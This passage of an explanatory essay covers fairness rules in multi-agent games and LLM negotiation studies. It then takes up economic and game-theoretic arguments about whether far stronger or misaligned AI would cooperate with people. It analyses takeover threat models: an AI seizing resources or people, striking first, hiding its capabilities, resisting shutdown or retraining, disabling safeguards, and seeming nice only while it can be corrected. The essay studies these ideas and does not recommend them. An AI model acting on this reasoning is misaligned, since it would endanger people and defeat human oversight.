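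Without a fairness rule, the agents gathered too many apples and zapped each other. The researchers then tried a method that penalises an agent for earning either less or more than the others. The low earners fell behind however well they behaved, and were penalised so heavily for it that they stopped moving. The high earners gathered the remaining apples at a sustainable rate. Judged only by how long the apples lasted, this group would look successful, even though half its members had stopped gathering.

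Another method rewarded agents for keeping their earnings close to the group's average. Low earners learned to zap high earners, who might have done nothing wrong, because that narrowed the gap.

Demir and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and so gets five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a cooperative partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three, so a rule that compares prison sentences would treat the betrayer as the victim.

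Their solution is to judge each agent by its own range of outcomes. If e is an agent's recent reward, and e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, its adjusted score is

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min).

In the example, the betrayer now scores 1 and the betrayed partner scores 0. The researchers also let agents with more influence over the environment have a stronger incentive to behave fairly. Agents could rely on what they saw and what nearby agents told them, so no agent needed to know everyone's rewards.

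With these changes, low earners took part again and stopped singling out high earners, and total rewards and sustainability improved. The revised rules helped in games where agents had different abilities, such as one where half could zap over a wider area.

However, a rule that measures each agent against its own range leaves the initial inequality in place. A low earner at the top of a very small range gets the same score as a high earner at the top of a large one. The rule helps unequal agents work together, but it doesn't show that their shares are just. The researchers also chose the extra weight for influential agents by hand, and real agents might disagree about who should bear it.

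### When one side has a better negotiator

People who use AI agents to bargain may gain an advantage just by using a stronger model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents negotiate the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

The researchers compared pairs of agents that both ran on DeepSeek-R1 with pairs in which one agent ran on GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model instead. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 in the same role, the weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more and the weaker sellers received 7 to 14 percent less. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed successfully. All the models are now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

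Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with goods that people owned. Sixty-nine employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents traded in four parallel markets without consulting them. In two of these markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both used Opus. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

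Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. But the participants were volunteers from one company, and they carried out only the trades from a market in which every agent ran on Opus, so the deals between unequal agents were simulated, although they involved real goods.

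A more capable model does not necessarily have a stronger bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied whether agents had a good alternative to a deal and how much time pressure they faced. In theory, an agent with a good alternative and plenty of time should concede less. The paper reports that models largely ignored these advantages, often conceding more when their position was strong and less when it was weak.

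Knowing what the other side valued did not reliably help agents either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), the agents that were told this understood it, but often used it to accommodate the other side without getting enough in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. So an agent can have a game-theoretic advantage and still fail to use it, at least with the models in these experiments.

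People with weaker agents may not realise that they are losing money. In Anthropic's experiment, participants gave deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. If people can't tell that their agent is getting them worse terms, they have no reason to replace it or refuse the deal, and the stronger side has no reason to offer more.

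## Would AI systems far stronger than people have reason to cooperate with them?

Someone who sells a bike through a weak negotiating agent may get too little for it, but the buyer still has to pay. An AI system stronger than any government could take the bike. Hume thought that justice would not protect creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, and people might be that weak compared with such an AI. Some economists and philosophers argue that it would still have selfish reasons to deal with people peacefully, and that this could be true even of a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those people want it to have.

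### Buying or stealing zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans. It wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with people in a strong position, then weakens their position in three steps.

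At first, governments can punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than be punished. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do if the theft would harm them more than carrying out the punishment would. Thompson notes that people might let small thefts pass, as they tolerate some crime now.

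Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other regions and people can move their production there. The local AI can take everything once, for a payoff of S. People then leave, and it gets only s in each later round. Or it can take a smaller amount, T, in every round and leave people enough to make them stay. If δ is the value it places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, restraint is, by the grim-trigger formula, at least as good when

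**δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)**.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67.

In the third version, people have nowhere to go. The condition stays the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Like Olson's ruler, the AI does better by taxing them than by taking everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might commit to a fixed tax so that people invest more.

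In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because it has many rivals and a weak hold on the territory. People can then protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay before they produce it. Suppose a completed trade is worth 40 to the AI, and it could get 30 by ignoring people and doing something else. Since the zinc arrives later, the AI pays in advance only if it values a later payoff at least three-quarters as much as an immediate one. Thompson adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

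Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is short-sighted. But some of the outcomes he considers better are still very bad, such as the AI enslaving people. He argues that a patient AI would feed and educate the people it enslaved, and give them medical care, as far as this raised their output. This argument gives the AI no reason to support anyone whose output is worth less than their upkeep.

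### If machines can mine the zinc

The AI's restraint in the second and third versions depends on s being lower than T. Thompson assumes s is lower, because output falls when people flee or give up. But an AI that seized the mines could run them with its own machines. The table shows what happens as those machines improve, with S fixed at 100, T at 40 and δ at 0.9.

| What the AI gets in each round after seizure (s) | Total from taxing people | Total from seizing everything |
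|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 190 |
| 40 | 400 | 460 |
| 60 | 400 | 640 |

Once machines produce as much as the tax brings in, seizure is better than taxation at any δ below 1. If they produce more, the advantage of seizure grows with patience. With s at 60, that advantage is 240 when δ is 0.9 and 2,040 when δ is 0.99. A long-lived AI would therefore have a stronger reason than a short-sighted one to replace people with something more productive. This means Thompson's list of three conditions holds only while people are hard to replace.

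Escape has the same weakness, because a rival AI welcomes refugees for what they produce. People whose work it doesn't need may find nobody willing to take them in. Rival AIs could also collude, as Thompson says, or merge their goals, as Dai suggested.

Producing less is a good defence against an AI that wants what people make, but not against one that wants their farmland or the energy they use, because these are worth taking even from people living at subsistence. People would also have to cut production together, because if some kept producing a surplus, the AI could rob them and would have less need to pay the others.

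Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay the AI to stop. If a cleaner process would cost the AI 10 and the pollution costs people 100, any payment between 10 and 100 would leave both better off. But this works only if people own something the AI wants and can't simply take. An AI that learns that people pay for restraint also has a reason to threaten them with more pollution.

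### Rights for AI systems

The law could change an AI's incentives before it becomes far stronger than people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating humanity but would take a serious risk by trying. It starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares only some of its goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has good reason to resist. Since governments would help the company, the AI also has reason to disable those governments.

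Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, and human attacks include shutting an AI down or changing its goals. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AIs won't help, because AIs that already expect to be deleted have nothing more to lose.

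A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, AIs obey while people exploit them because obeying gives them a payoff of 1,500 and fighting gives them 1,000. But if exploitation became harsh enough to push the payoff from obeying below 1,000, they would fight again. People also cannot credibly promise to respect this right as AIs become more capable, since it benefits AIs only at people's expense.

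People and AIs also could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one side broke it and won the war, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. They think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary.

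In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting here and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if future trades count for less, or might never happen, even an endless series of them is worth only 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. Traders who make thousands of deals a day could easily have a δ above 0.9994. But the incentive to cooperate depends on whether all future trade is worth more than the prize from a successful attack, not on the number of trades.

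Trade also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. The game has become a stag hunt, so each side needs enough confidence in the other. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total. If the other side will choose peace with probability p, trading is better when

6,000p > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or **p > 1/2**.

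If trade is worth 14,000, p only has to exceed 1/10. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most convincing when both sides expect to gain a lot from each other for a long time.

Two studies of human conflicts suggest that shared economic interests can reduce hostility. Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. Jha and Moses Shayo later gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved only humans, and neither side could easily replace the other.

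### Would a free AI obey the law?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, also favours giving AIs legal freedom, including the right to own property. He argues that an AI that wants only paperclips can still be a good neighbour. If it is about as capable as a person, it will get more paperclips by buying or making them than by stealing, because a thief risks prison or deactivation. The argument doesn't cover an AI that values theft for its own sake, but Barnett thinks few AIs would have such goals.

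Critics reply that a right to own property doesn't remove the temptation to break other laws. An AI that can't fall ill might profit from secretly starting a pandemic, for instance if it could then take over its human competitors' business. Suppose a crime would double an AI's wealth if it stayed secret and wipe out that wealth if it were discovered. The AI would gain on average if the chance of discovery were below one half. To deter it, people would need to detect at least half of such crimes, even when the AI was cleverer than the investigators.

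The two sides also disagree about why people obey the law. The critics think that most people want to fit in and so rarely search for profitable crimes, whereas an AI without this bias might consider every one. Barnett answers that people avoid cheating mainly because it usually fails. When cheating works, he says, it spreads, as it did among many students once ChatGPT could write their essays, and institutions have to adapt. If he is right, AIs facing similar institutions should behave much as people do. The experiments with anonymous games partly support both views, since many people gave money away even when they were anonymous, but usually gave less as the games went on. Either way, people would need to keep improving their institutions as fast as AIs found ways around them.

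### What comparative advantage guarantees

All these bargains require people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people have nothing to offer, "private law rights will generate no human safety". People could sell land and other resources, but only until they had sold them all. For the bargains to last, people's work would have to remain valuable.

AI systems far stronger than people might have reason to cooperate with them for some time. The AIs could find some physical tasks hard to master, or prefer that people do certain things. Even an AI that did everything better could gain by trading with people, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice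 $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. Thompson makes the same point about a superintelligence that could mine zinc itself but has better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is scarce. If Alice could rent a copy of herself for $20 an hour, the copy would do the return for $10. Betty could charge no more than that, so eight returns a day would earn her at most $80. If food and rent cost her $100 a day, she could not live on that, although she and Alice would still gain from each trade. An AI's time may be scarce as long as chips and electricity are, which could keep wages up for years. But the owners of AI systems have a strong incentive to build more chips and power stations. These also use land and energy that people need, which could raise the cost of living.

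Horses faced this problem in the twentieth century. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A tractor could often do the work for less than it cost to feed the animals, even though they pulled ploughs as well as before. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares and live on the income, but they then depend on others to respect their property.

Comparative advantage gives a far stronger AI no reason to cooperate with people, because it compares trading only with doing everything oneself, and not with taking what the other party owns. Suppose Alice saves $200 a year by hiring Betty to do her taxes, and Betty's house is worth $500,000. If nothing prevented Alice from taking the house, she would gain as much at once as she would by hiring Betty for 2,500 years. The law and Alice's conscience protect Betty. An AI that could ignore the law would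 leave the house alone only if it had a conscience or some other reason to.

Salib and Goldstein mention that people could make seizing power less attractive to an AI by building a system that would automatically destroy whatever the AI wanted if it took over. The Soviet Union similarly prepared to launch nuclear missiles even if its leaders were dead. Such a system would give people some power even if they had no useful work to offer. But an accident could set it off, and a much more capable AI might find a way to disable it.

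### Deals with a growing power

AI systems may go from weaker than people to far stronger within a few years. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses Fearon's theory to ask whether the two sides could make peace during that shift. He expects them to have unusual trouble finding and keeping a deal that both prefer to war.

People and AIs may disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of military victory from a score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, and there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools.

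If humans and AIs did start fighting, they might have trouble limiting the conflict. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a river because each side can see what the other is doing and has something similar to protect. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and some of their data centres may be in human cities. The two sides would then struggle to find a limit that meant the same to both.

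The speed of change is a more serious difficulty because it creates the commitment problem. If people expect AIs to demand much better terms once they are stronger, people may do better to fight while they still have the advantage. The AIs can foresee this and may strike first or hide their capabilities.

Fearon later argued that bargaining may still prevent war when power shifts gradually, because the rising side can compensate the other in advance for each small loss. Before a sudden drop in the other side's power, even everything the two share that year may not be enough compensation. Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, especially if AI systems help to design their successors. He suggests that people limit this growth, measure AI abilities better and trade more with AIs. They could even give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides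 had a border to respect. But some compromises would change the balance of power, such as an AI accepting an off-switch, which weakens it, or people letting it improve itself, which strengthens it. The side that gains power can then demand better terms.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that models of war don't apply to much stronger ones, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. Barnett's critics say that as the gap in power widens, the AIs could demand more each year in return for not attacking, since they would lose less in an attack. If people could no longer do any damage, the best offer might be a painless death. Accepting would still be better for both sides than a war, so it would count as a successful deal under bargaining theory.

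### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without a war or hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments can succeed while doing less and less for people. No one has to plan this, because each replacement may save money or improve a service.

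A government might collect 30 units a year in taxes from its citizens and spend 20 on their schools and hospitals. Educated, healthy people produce more, so the spending pays for itself. If AI companies paid 500 a year and taxes on people's work brought in only 2, the government, unlike Olson's ruler, would no longer depend on its people's work. The same 20 units would become a net cost, and a rival state that spent them on weapons or data centres might pull ahead.

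Citizens can also restrain a government by striking or protesting, and soldiers can refuse to fire on them. A government with AI workers and AI police has less to fear from strikes, protests, or disobedient soldiers. Courts and elections would still exist, but officials might find it easier to ignore them. As in Weingast's model, a constitution is hard to enforce if citizens can no longer punish officials for breaking it.

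Oil states are an imperfect test of whether governments look after people they don't need. Many governments that live off oil largely ignore their citizens, but Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. So a government doesn't automatically abandon people when it stops depending on their taxes. Most rich countries also support pensioners who will never work again. Yet Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals, courts and army, and pensioners have votes and working relatives. Nobody has seen how a government behaves when it needs almost none of its citizens.

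Laws that give people a share in the wealth AI produces could help, especially if people pass them while they still have the power to insist. But people would then depend on later governments to keep those laws, as the French Protestants did once they had lost their fortresses.

### Could an AI simply be nice?

Incentives fail in these cases because the AI, or the government, gains more by neglecting people than by dealing with them. An AI that cared about people would gain less by neglecting them. In the zinc example, suppose that machines bring in 60 a round and that δ is 0.9, so seizure is worth 240 more than taxation. Suppose also that seizure would do people 10,000 units of harm. If the AI counts each unit of harm as a loss of 0.024 to itself, the advantage of seizure disappears. Even weak concern might therefore save people's lives, as long as the AI's gain from harming them stayed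 small compared with the harm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses what such concern might involve in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where "Clippy" is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips. He argues that being nice partly means responding directly to what others want, because they want it. For example, a nice person may help a friend find a rare stamp without caring about stamps. An AI with this trait could have very different tastes from ours and still give weight to our wishes.

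Carlsmith also considers the liberal norms that let people with different values live side by side, such as respecting each other's property and not using force. An AI that followed these norms could turn everything it owned into paperclips and leave the rest of the world alone. On this view, developers don't have to give an AI exactly the right ultimate goals, and could aim for one that treats people decently while pursuing its own. Gaus hoped for something similar among people who disagree about morality.

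Niceness and liberal norms would protect people in different ways. An AI that followed liberal norms would not steal or use force, but it could still let people starve if they owned nothing and nobody would pay for their work. A nice AI would want to feed them, but it might interfere in their lives if it thought it understood their wishes better than they did. People would be safest with an AI that had both traits, because it would help those in need and let them refuse.

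An AI might not have either. Human kindness probably developed among rough equals, who could return a favour or punish a bully. If people are kind because kindness usually benefited them in such groups, an AI with no equals may never become kind, or may stop being kind once it has nothing to fear. How people treat animals lends some support to this worry. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as a reason not to expect people to grant AIs, out of kindness, rights that require sacrifices from people. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on an AI's kindness towards people.

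But a trait can extend beyond the conditions that produced it. People care for relatives with severe disabilities and rescue injured birds, even though they may never be repaid. AI systems also acquire their habits differently from people. Developers train them on human writing, which contains a great deal of kindness to the weak, and then reward considerate answers. Developers might therefore produce a nice AI without first putting it among equals.

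It would be hard to know whether they had succeeded. As long as people could correct it, an AI that only found it useful to seem nice would give the same answers as a nice one. Experiments with current models give mixed evidence about how AIs use power. In Borah's simulation, some kings preserved the common pool and others emptied it. But they only had power over other programs in a simple game. Developers have no safe way to test how an AI would behave if it really could do as it liked.

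### Niceness under competition

An AI that is kind to people would also have to survive among other AIs. Suppose two AIs begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a little on people and grows by 9 percent. After a century, the second has about 29 percent of their combined resources, and after five centuries it has about 1 percent. Unless something rewards the second AI's kindness, competition will gradually leave most resources to the first.

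In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers the more hopeful possibility that competition might favour human-like traits in AIs, such as honesty and a sense of fairness. This might happen if many AIs have to deal with each other repeatedly and none can dominate the rest. Evolution was fiercely competitive too, yet it produced people who love their children, make friends and keep promises, and many of these traits helped our ancestors to cooperate.

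But AIs may not stay in that position for long. An AI might be able to copy itself a million times or merge with a rival, which no person can do. Copies with the same goal would have less need to earn each other's trust, and a few very large AIs could replace many small ones. AIs that could read each other's code might also rely on proof of how another AI will behave, instead of judging its character as people do with each other. Competition would then favor whatever traits made these arrangements work, and those traits might not be much like human decency.

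Even if AIs became fair to each other, they could leave people out, as Hutchins feared. Barnett gives one reason why they might not. Today's most advanced AI will soon be weaker than its successors, so it has an interest in a norm that protects the less capable. Suppose protecting older systems takes 1 unit of each generation's resources, and being protected by the next generation is worth 10. Each generation then gains by keeping the norm if there is more than a one in ten chance that its successors will protect it if it does and won't if it doesn't. People would benefit if the norm covered everyone less capable. But AIs could use fewer resources by protecting only older AIs, and their successors might not care whether they had protected people too.

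Other AIs would care how an AI treats people if they took it as a sign of the AI's character. Someone choosing a business partner may learn something from how a candidate treats a waiter, who can do little for either of them. If AIs judged each other this way, one that was kind to people might win more partners and grow faster than its rivals, instead of 1 percent more slowly. The sign would be useful only if AIs that were cruel to people were also likely to cheat other AIs, and if potential partners had no better way to tell which AIs would cheat.
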